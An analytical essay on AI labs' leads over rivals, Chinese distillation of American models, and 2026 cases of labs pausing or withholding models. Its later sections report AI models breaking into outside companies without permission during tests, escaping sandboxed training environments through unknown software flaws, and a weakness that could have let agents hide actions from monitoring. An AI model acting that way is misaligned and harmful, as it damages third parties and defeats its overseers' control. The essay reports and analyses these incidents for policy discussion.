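Theft could help a follower most, because stealing a model's weights gives them the whole model at once. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) write that well-funded, state-backed hackers can already steal weights and that AI companies cannot stop them.

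Staff who change jobs take ideas with them, but they mostly move within the United States. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites research that followed 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still at one in 2025. Moving between American labs is much easier. Coxon, for example, went from OpenAI to Anthropic.

### The Institute for Progress estimate

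IFP has estimated how much distillation is worth to China. ChinaTalk sets out the reasoning, which has three steps:

1. The top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese labs, even including what the Chinese labs rent abroad.
2. Going by how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months.
3. Distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months, which leaves a lead of about 6.5.

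Each step up in capability takes a multiple of the previous amount of computing power, so increases in computing power are easiest to understand in doublings. Sixteen times as much is four doublings, and if those correspond to 13 months, each doubling corresponds to about three and a quarter months.

For the third step, IFP relied partly on experiments in which DeepSeek distilled its R1 reasoning model into smaller models. Hindustan Times describes a result of this kind, in which a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's most powerful model. This shows that distillation can work very well, but it is an uncertain guide to what Chinese labs gain from Claude. DeepSeek was copying its own model, so it could use all of the model's reasoning, and a mathematics test covers only part of what a frontier model can do.

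The lead that remains after the third step agrees with what people observe. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts Chinese models six and a half months behind across dozens of tests. But the agreement depends on the figure of 16. IFP's own report from August 2026 gives an American advantage of about 10 times, and Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 in which the United States has 74% of the world's high-end AI computing power and China has 14%, a ratio of about five. The Federal Reserve compared countries, whereas IFP's later estimate compares labs, so both could be right. With three and a quarter months for each doubling, the ratios give these results:

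| American advantage in computing power | Lead without distillation | Lead if distillation recovers 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 times | 7.8 months | 1.3 months |
| 10 times | 10.8 months | 4.3 months |
| 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months |

At the lowest ratio, distillation can't be recovering as much as IFP estimates, because the real lead is much longer than 1.3 months.

Other estimates are similar, but not all of them are independent. Saif Khan, who told Hindustan Times that without distillation the gap could almost double, also co-wrote IFP's August report. That report cites an American industry estimate that countering distillation could add about seven months to the American lead. The industry has an interest in the answer, since it wants the government to act against distillation. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, asks policymakers to find out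 how much distillation contributes before they restrict AI models because of it.

Chinese labs may also have made up some of the difference on their own. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* says that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and that Chinese labs have published genuine innovations. ChinaTalk accepts that they have innovated, especially in efficiency, but replies that American labs can run more experiments and also benefit from Chinese innovations. If Brookings is right, China depends on the United States to close less than half of a 13-month gap. ChinaTalk suspects that drafting as a whole is worth more than 6.5 months, because IFP counted only distillation, and concludes that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting.

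### If every American lab slowed down

These estimates matter for restraint because a follower that depends on the leader slows down when the leader does. Suppose drafting always halves the American lead. Without drafting, the present lead of 6.5 months would be 13. If all American labs delayed by six months, the lead without drafting would fall to seven months, and the actual lead would fall to 3.5. The Americans would lose three months of lead by delaying six, so f is 0.5. By the formula from the opening section, they could delay by up to 13 months before China overtook them.

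A short American delay might not slow a follower at first, because a follower that is six months behind still has six months of the leader's work to learn from.

ChinaTalk considers two ways in which the United States could slow down. In the first, the government limits what labs put into AI development, for instance by capping computing power or the use of AI to automate research. ChinaTalk expects the United States would then lose a good part of its lead but probably not all of it, because halving computing power does not halve the lead. IFP estimates that it takes one doubling off the lead, which would reduce the lead without drafting from 13 months to about 10, and the actual lead from 6.5 months to about 5. Even if American labs gave up three quarters of their computing power, they would still be about three months ahead.

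This arithmetic applies only to limits on computing power. A ban on using AI to automate research could set American labs back further if Chinese labs came to rely on automated research.

In ChinaTalk's second scenario, labs keep building but hold each model back longer for testing. ChinaTalk does not count this as pacing, since capabilities grow as fast as before. If drafting gains China about six months and American labs hold their models back for six more months, Chinese labs lose roughly six months of new models to learn from. The true gap would probably stay the same and might widen. The American labs would lose revenue, though ChinaTalk doubts that all of it would go to Chinese competitors.

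Holding models back stops followers from distilling them, but stolen weights and leaked methods would still reach followers. Holding back would also make the American lead look smaller than it is. If American companies hid their newest models for an extra six months, China would seem to have almost caught up, at least until Chinese labs slowed down too.

Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks the worry is more psychological than technical, and that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI. Sacks has said that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead", so every month counts. Someone who believes every month counts will probably not feel safer with a lead of nine or ten months.

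ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate without necessarily needing an agreement with China. The estimates support this for a slowdown of a few months, but not for the many years that Lifland wants. Amodei's extra year or two of alignment work falls in between, since even one year would use up nearly all of the 13 months.

### Defences against distillation

American labs have been trying to limit how much followers learn from their models. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning from users, run classifiers that look for attempts to extract it, and check any reasoning that users send back. Anthropic also charges for requests that Claude refuses because it suspects distillation. The company reports early evidence of a 90 to 99% drop in the data that distillers collect, and it may lose 5 to 7% of its revenue as a result. OpenAI says its own testers used to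 recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now succeed in less than 1%.

The defences show signs of working. A person familiar with Z.AI told The Business Times that the defences were partly responsible for delaying the company's next flagship model, GLM-5.5. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that blocking distillation will have a quicker effect than limiting computing power, because it hampers the post-training that Chinese labs do for intermediate releases. He said limits on computing power will have a major effect on the pretraining of flagship models. But the new chip rule took effect within weeks of the defences, so it will be hard to tell which caused later delays.

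Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its safeguards. According to ChinaTalk, a grey market in China resells access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and some sellers also sell their customers' prompts and Claude's answers as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models improved dramatically when trained on these reconstructions. Hiding the reasoning also does little to protect programming skills, because customers have to see the code Claude writes and most of the actions it takes. A follower can run that code and train on whatever works.

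If the defences hold, they will make the American lead longer but the followers less dependent. On the assumptions above, ending all drafting would raise L from 6.5 to 13 months and lower f from 0.5 to zero. American labs could still delay by 13 months at most, but they would be further ahead during any shorter delay. After six months, they would be seven months ahead instead of 3.5.

Some people in China think losing access might help them. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned the company's AI lab from distilling anyone else's models. One reported reason was to avoid angering the White House. Another was that distillation might let ByteDance keep closing the gap with Claude but would make it hard to get ahead. If Chinese labs respond to the defences by building up their own research, they may be slower for a year or two and harder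 to hold back afterwards.

### If only one lab slowed down

Most of these results don't apply to a careful lab that slows down alone, because they describe all American labs slowing down together. Its nearest rival is another American lab, which has similar chips and is perhaps two months behind. That rival depends less on distillation, since it can do its own reinforcement learning at full scale. When one American lab slows down, Chinese labs can still copy the others. Toner's testimony shows that they have already collected outputs from more than one American lab.

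Nobody has measured f for a single lab. The table therefore uses a low value of 0.1, for rivals that learn little from the careful lab, and a high value of 0.5:

| Who slows down | Lead (L) | Share (f) | Longest delay without being overtaken | Effect of a six-month delay on the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All American labs | 6.5 months | 0.5 | 13 months | 6 months later |
| All American labs | 6.5 months | 0.1 | 7.2 months | 6 months later |
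| One lab | 2 months | 0.5 | 4 months | 5 months later |
| One lab | 2 months | 0.1 | 2.2 months | 2.6 months later |

With the low value, a lab that holds back for six months loses first place after 2.2 months and delays the frontier by only 2.6 months. When it resumed, Chinese developers would also be close behind, because they would have kept following the new leader. Anthropic postponed its pretraining run by six weeks, and at either value a lab with a two-month lead could do that without losing first place.

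There is some case for the high value. Interconnects notes that followers can use many companies' models to process data, but that one tends to be best for a given job. Claude seems to be the favourite for programming, judging by what Alibaba and MiniMax collected. If Anthropic alone held back its best programming model, Chinese labs would have to train on the outputs of a model they like less. That would slow them more than a pause by a lab whose models few of them copy, but it would hardly slow OpenAI or Google.

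Defences against distillation have a similar weakness when one lab acts alone, because distillers can move to whichever lab protects its models least. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun to share information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, according to an account from Fudan University in Shanghai citing Bloomberg. So the labs can already cooperate to some extent against followers, which is much less contentious than agreeing to slow down.

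### Whether a short lead could be decisive

All of this assumes that a two-month lead will be worth about as much next year as it is now. The selection argument for staying in front depends on small leads growing. If they do, a careful lab that gives up two months of lead might never regain them.

A lead can become more valuable without becoming longer if AI speeds up research. Suppose a new model doubles the speed of research at any lab that has it, and the leader gets it two months before its rival. In those two months, the leader makes as much progress as it used to make in four. When the rival gets a similar model, it speeds up too and is still two months behind, but the gap in capability is now twice what it was.

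The lead also lengthens if the leader gets more out of the same model than its rival does. A lab with more chips can run more copies of an AI researcher and test more of their ideas. This would favour American labs over Chinese ones much more than one American lab over another.

So far, the evidence that AI is speeding up its own development is mixed. Fist and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's models improved performance on an open AI safety problem by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time. On Anthropic's own benchmarks, its Mythos models follow a new, steeper trend. But Epoch AI's independent index showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. The index did start to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time labs turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, which suggests that new training methods caused that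 change. Fist and colleagues add that even full automation might only maintain the current rate of progress, since labs could run short of computing power or find that each improvement takes more effort than the last.

The leads also don't appear to be compounding. Google was slightly ahead of OpenAI on Epoch's index at the end of 2025, Anthropic led on Arena in March 2026, and Anthropic had the top public model on the Artificial Analysis index in November. These measures don't show one lab steadily pulling away, though they don't cover what labs have kept internal. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Chinese open-weight models were catching up until July 2026. Tom's Hardware reported in November that the gap might grow to nine months, but attributed this to distillation defences and scarce chips.

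If AI research is automated, public releases will become an even worse guide to who is ahead. A lab could use its best model internally for months, and competitors could neither distil it nor see how quickly it was improving. They would also have more reason to steal it. Fist and colleagues expect that foreign adversaries would prioritize stealing the weights of any model that could fully automate AI research, because they could use it to improve their own models. A successful theft would erase the lead, however long it had been, because the thief would have both the leader's model and its ability to automate research.

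## What rivals did when a lab held back

Labs have withheld models or paused training several times since 2019, so we can compare the arguments about restraint with what happened. A careful lab should lose ground while it waits if holding back mainly reduces its influence, and some rivals should wait too if holding back sets an example. The two oldest cases are the easiest to judge because their outcomes are known. The cases from 2026 are closer to the present dispute, but most public information about them comes from the labs.

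### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but released only a small version, with about a twelfth of the full model's parameters. It feared that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others online or automate spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model on 5 November.

By then others had caught up. Nvidia had trained a language model more than five times as large, and Salesforce had released one of about the same size. OpenAI had described its method in a paper, so anyone with enough money and skill could repeat the work. Two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, trained their own copy of the full-size model with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They released it in August, so OpenAI's restraint had kept a model of this kind from the public for about six months.

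At least one person followed OpenAI's example. Connor Leahy, a student in Germany, had trained his own version of GPT-2 and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere. Although he did not think GPT-2 was very dangerous, he thought someone would eventually build a model that was, and that researchers should be in the habit of waiting before they publish by then.

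OpenAI kept its place at the frontier, and in 2020 it built GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large as GPT-2. It sold access to the model without publishing its parameters. When OpenAI finally released the full GPT-2, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Critics who had accused it of exaggerating the danger for publicity could take this as proof. Supporters could answer that the wait gave researchers time to study the smaller versions and build tools for detecting machine-written text.

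### The first Claude

Anthropic trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November of that year, and by a widely quoted estimate it had 100 million users two months later. Microsoft and Google both announced chatbots in February 2023, and Anthropic released Claude in March.

Anthropic had not announced its model, so OpenAI had no public example to follow. Google had demonstrated a chatbot called LaMDA in 2021 but had also kept it from the public. At least two companies were holding back chatbots they could have launched, but OpenAI's launch alone was enough to start the race.

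By not launching Claude in the summer of 2022, Anthropic lost the chance to be first with a popular chatbot, and ChatGPT is still better known. But Anthropic did not permanently lose its place at the frontier, since Karpf described it in 2026 as the company winning the race. The delay also probably made the public race to build chatbots start some months later.

### Mythos

Anthropic held Mythos back from general release between February and June 2026. It disclosed the model's hacking abilities in April and let only selected organisations use a version called Claude Mythos Preview. In June it released a model of the same level to everyone, with safeguards that restrict help with hacking and biology.

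OpenAI faced a similar decision in August. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, the company slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" danger level in its safety policy. That was about six months after Anthropic had Mythos. The interval is only a rough guide to Anthropic's lead in hacking ability, because the two companies measured their models on different scales.

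Restricted release is the practice rivals are most likely to have copied from Anthropic. By August, Axios was listing the release of models to select partners first as a practice of both Anthropic and OpenAI. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) also traces that summer's caution to the Mythos models. But OpenAI had written most of its safety policy in 2023, so its own rules already gave it a reason to restrict Astra.

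Anthropic did not lose its place in this case either. It had the top public model on the Artificial Analysis index in November, five months after the general release. Its researchers could use Mythos the whole time, so the company gave up sales and publicity but could keep developing models.

### The summer pauses

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations without permission during tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar admissions by Meta in August and Google in September. OpenAI and Anthropic both call themselves careful, so these incidents make it harder to argue that a careful lab's lead protects the world from such accidents. They do not show that the four labs are equally careless, because a lab that searches its records thoroughly will find and report more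 incidents.

OpenAI first halted some uses of its frontier models on its research computers, including runs that could execute code. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it strengthened the research environments and expanded its monitoring. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that smaller training runs and evaluations were still under way when the company announced the pause on 18 August. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the company as saying its largest planned run would wait until it had more evidence of alignment. OpenAI later said it restarted that run on 28 August.

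Four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. It therefore looked as if the company with the more cautious reputation had refused to slow down while its rival did. At the end of August, Anthropic revealed that it had paused some work as well. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* gives the details:

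- Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly stopped its own.
- For several weeks it stopped using higher-risk reinforcement learning environments to train unreleased models. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments were still waiting for a manual review or better monitoring.
- It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, while product teams stopped developing new features. A team could return to its old work only after meeting set security criteria.

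Nolan reports that the transfer of engineers began in April, before Anthropic disclosed any of the incidents. The pauses in training and testing came after the incidents.

The two companies paused at about the same time, but there is little sign that either followed the other. OpenAI announced its pause after it had resumed some training, and Anthropic announced its own after several weeks. Each had just discovered what its models had done, which is reason enough to pause. A commentator known as Roon, whom many believe to be an OpenAI researcher, wondered on X whether the pauses were a success for the *Pacing the Frontier* petition. He added that next time the labs should slow down "proactively", before they lose control of anything. The petition may have made it easier for executives to pause, but the same wave of incidents had prompted the petition.

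The PYMNTS headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted the two companies. Meta had a similar reason for caution, since it had disclosed two weeks before OpenAI's announcement that its own Muse model had hacked another company during a test. But it had been spending heavily to catch up with the leaders since 2025. If Meta was speeding up in August 2026, it was probably carrying out plans it had made before OpenAI paused.

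### Other reasons to pause

A pause can benefit a company in ways unrelated to safety. Siegler mentions the suspicion that the leading labs want to shut out competitors, need to control their spending before going public, or have run out of computing power. He also thinks they may be frightened by what their newest models do.

There is some evidence that OpenAI was short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that heavy use of Astra led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September. A company short of computing power loses less by pausing a training run, because it may be able to use some of the idle chips to serve customers. But OpenAI stopped accepting subscribers after the August pause, and a shortage could not explain why it also spent the pause repairing its test environments.

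Several of OpenAI's safety leaders had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, suggested to Axios that the company would have lost even more researchers without a pause. If he is right, pausing set OpenAI back less than it seems, because carrying on would also have slowed its research.

### OpenAI's September pause

Siddiqui also reports that Altman told staff in September about the possibility of coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs, though he might have had trouble getting them to agree. Within about two weeks, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models without its rivals, after one of its research models had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet.

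This pause covered more work than the one in August, but it was shorter. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after stopping. OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October, so a rival that had decided to match the pause in early October would have been pausing alone for three weeks without knowing it.

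OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes what the company did with the time. It moved training and evaluation into offline environments and had its strongest models try to break out. The models escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet by exploiting previously unknown software flaws. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites rely on. OpenAI reported it to the tool's developers, which also benefited people outside the company. OpenAI also said it had found no route to the internet that its agents could easily exploit while hiding their activity.

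Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One of them could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told both groups that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but neither had verified the fixes.

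OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, released Claude Opus 5.5 during the pause. Reuters reported the launch on 22 September, two days after the pause began. Anthropic must have prepared the launch well before then, so it was not taking advantage of the pause, but it did not postpone it either.

On 28 September, OpenAI also halted the rollout of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU attributes the decision to safety concerns among OpenAI's researchers and the need to weigh the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI was withholding a finished model, as Anthropic had done with Mythos, but it continued to release others. In mid-November, Google compared one of its own new models with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol.

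OpenAI has since written in *People must remain in control of the future* that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". It complains that it has to make such decisions without knowing whether other labs keep to comparable standards. The company may well be right about the cost, but it does not quantify it, and it makes the claim while calling for standards that would bind its competitors.

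### Anthropic's delay in November

Unlike the earlier pauses, the one announced on 30 November was not prompted by an incident, according to Anthropic. StanislavKrym quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and security for the next generation of models than it had at the time. Anthropic therefore postponed pretraining from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. Roon had asked for this kind of proactive restraint in the summer.

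In the same announcement, Anthropic also introduced its 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help develop more capable ones. It put new launches on hold as well, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a republished and openly hostile commentary, attributes the hold to Anthropic wanting to get better at flagging misuse first. Anthropic had released new versions of two models only three weeks earlier, so it could stop launching for a while without having an old product on the market.

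Commenters on StanislavKrym's post disagreed about how much Anthropic was giving up. One wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would spend the six-week delay on the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick, because Amodei had made the promise so publicly. A third, Roger Dearnaley, said OpenAI's safety problems that autumn had slowed it by about six weeks too. If so, Anthropic could delay without falling behind its closest rival.

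The delay also came while Anthropic was moving unusually fast. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) describes a review from a few weeks earlier in which METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as quickly as a year before. METR's researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI. If Anthropic kept up this pace for a year but made no progress for six weeks of it, it would still make as much progress in the other 46 weeks as it used to make in 92. Amodei can therefore call six weeks a large concession in a close race, and his critics can say that Anthropic is still moving much faster than in 2025.

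OpenAI responded within hours by proposing limits on superintelligence. It also decided to publish how its models' perplexity had changed over time. This was a small concession, because OpenAI considers these figures commercially sensitive and competitors could use them to judge how quickly it is progressing. It did not announce a delay of its own.

### What competitors released that autumn

Google is the clearest example of a competitor that kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 models released between mid-October and 18 November, when Kavukcuoglu announced the last in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). According to Mint's *Google launches Gemini 4 Neon with Carbon-level performance at 3x speed*, Google claims that Neon matches or beats Carbon, the larger model above it in the range, and is three times as fast and 60% cheaper.

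Google put Neon third on the Artificial Analysis index, with 61 points. Webtekno's *Google, Claude Opus 5.5 ve GPT-6.2 Sol'a Rakip Olan Yeni Yapay Zekâ* lists the rivals in Google's comparison as Claude Opus 5.5, with 59, and GPT-6.2 Sol, with 57. Google had chosen rivals of a similar class, and Anthropic's strongest public model, Claude Fable 5.2, still scored higher than Neon. The comparison therefore doesn't show that Google had overtaken two labs that were holding back.

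The Chinese developer Moonshot had released a new model by November, while Z.AI, also Chinese, was late with its next flagship. Both are little evidence of how Chinese labs respond when American ones pause.

Google's releases are not evidence that a rival speeds up when others hold back. All four Gemini 4 models came out before Anthropic's announcement on 30 November. A frontier model takes months to train and test, so Google must have started work on them before OpenAI's September pause and probably before the August one. If a competitor responded to the pauses of 2026 by investing more or testing less, the results might not appear until 2027.

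Google had its own reasons to be cautious. In September it admitted, only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked, that its model had broken into three companies during a test in May. That same month, according to Freedom Bunker, Google's Logan Kilpatrick said the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". A critic of Amodei's essay contrasted Google's apparent progress with Amodei's request that the government stop it.

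### The cases side by side

| Case | What the lab held back, and for how long | What rivals did meanwhile | Whether anyone followed | The lab's place afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | The full model, for almost nine months | Students released a copy after six months, and Nvidia trained a larger model | One student withheld his version | OpenAI built GPT-3 the next year |
| First Claude, 2022 | The model, from spring 2022 to March 2023 | OpenAI launched ChatGPT | No, and Anthropic had not announced the model | Behind ChatGPT with the public, but back in front by 2026 |
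| Claude Mythos, 2026 | General release, from February to June | OpenAI developed Astra | OpenAI restricted Astra, partly under its own older rules | Top public model in November |
| OpenAI's August pause | Some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and its largest run until 28 August | Anthropic paused some training without announcing it | Probably not, since both labs were reacting to incidents | Launched Astra in September |
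| Anthropic's summer pauses | Riskier training environments for several weeks, and some evaluations | OpenAI paused some training too | Probably not, for the same reason | Released new models in September |
| OpenAI's September pause | Training and internal use of its most capable models, for 11 days | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic did not postpone its launch | Still among the leaders |
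| GPT-6.1 Astra | One model's rollout, from 28 September | Google released four Gemini 4 models | Google did not | OpenAI had other new models on the market by November |
| Anthropic's November delay | Pretraining for at least six weeks, launches until further notice, and some research use of new models for 14 days | OpenAI proposed shared limits | OpenAI published its perplexity figures but announced no delay | Too early to tell |

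### Whether holding back cost the labs their place

None of these labs lost its place at the frontier for long. This suggests that restraint isn't always commercially fatal, but few people think it always is, and most of the delays were too short to test a more moderate claim. OpenAI's two general pauses in training total 25 days, and even Anthropic's six-week delay was shorter than a two-month lead.

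The longer delays were in releasing models. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 for almost nine months, and Anthropic withheld the first Claude for most of a year and Mythos for four months. In each case the lab's researchers still had the model and could work on its successor. The closest any lab came to stopping frontier work was in September 2026, when OpenAI halted both training and internal use of its strongest models for 11 days.

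Holding back can also hurt a lab even if no rival overtakes it. Amodei says Anthropic gave up much of its lead with Mythos, and OpenAI says its September pause was costly. Both companies want legislation or standards that would also apply to their rivals, so both have a reason to emphasise how much they lose by holding back alone. Investors seemed less worried. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day it announced its delay, though index funds were buying the stock that day anyway.

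The two companies' pauses also fell close together. If OpenAI and Anthropic each lose a few weeks in the same season, neither gains much on the other, and both may lose ground to Google. Anthropic therefore might have lost more ground during its delay if OpenAI had been training at full speed all autumn.

### Whether rivals follow

The evidence that rivals copy restraint is strongest where copying requires little sacrifice. Restricting access to a dangerous model lets a lab keep using it and sell it to approved customers, and OpenAI adopted this practice within months of Mythos. Pausing training is a bigger sacrifice, and no leading lab has clearly done it because another did. Two labs did pause in the same summer, but each had just learned that its own models had attacked outsiders.

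Secrecy makes it hard for labs to follow one another. The labs disclosed their summer pauses late, and OpenAI waited three weeks to announce that its September pause had ended. An executive willing to pause alongside a competitor had no good opportunity to do so. Altman discussed coordinating a pause in September, but OpenAI and its rivals never announced a coordinated pause.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the summer pauses were a good first step. But he wanted predictable pacing that outsiders could verify, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". The November delay is somewhat closer to this because Anthropic gave a date in advance and named security and alignment as the standards it wanted to improve. However, Anthropic will decide for itself in January whether those standards are high enough.

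### What would have happened otherwise

Nobody can observe what would have happened if these labs had not held back. If OpenAI had released GPT-2 in full in February 2019, people might have misused it on a large scale or done little with it. If Anthropic had launched Claude in the summer of 2022, Google might have rushed out a chatbot half a year earlier. Or the public might have paid little attention to a product from a little-known company, and the race would still have started with ChatGPT.

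Training might not have continued smoothly without the pauses after incidents, though people usually assume it would have when they assess those pauses. OpenAI had test environments that its agents could escape from, and carrying on might have led to another break-in, a longer interruption and perhaps a government order to stop. Compared with that, 11 days of repairs may not have put OpenAI at any disadvantage. A company in this position would want to pause even if it cared only about profit, so the case is weak evidence that companies will hold back when doing so is against their interests.

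Much of the work also continued. OpenAI ran smaller training jobs in August, and Anthropic is still doing smaller research runs while its next flagship waits. A pause therefore slows a lab by less than its length implies. The AI Futures Project estimates that a six-week postponement sets dangerous capabilities back by only days, which suggests that the difference can be very large.

The list of cases is unrepresentative because it contains only restraint that companies disclosed or journalists uncovered. The public learned about the first Claude because Anthropic described it a year later, after the company had become a success. A small lab that held back in 2022, ran out of money and closed would not have published an essay about it. Companies can also describe an ordinary delay as a safety measure, or keep quiet about a real safety measure to hide their progress from rivals.

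A better test may come soon. Amodei says Anthropic will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Another month would take the delay past ten weeks, probably longer than the company's lead over its nearest American rival. If both companies say what they are doing, outsiders could then see whether that rival uses the time to overtake Anthropic or slows down as well.
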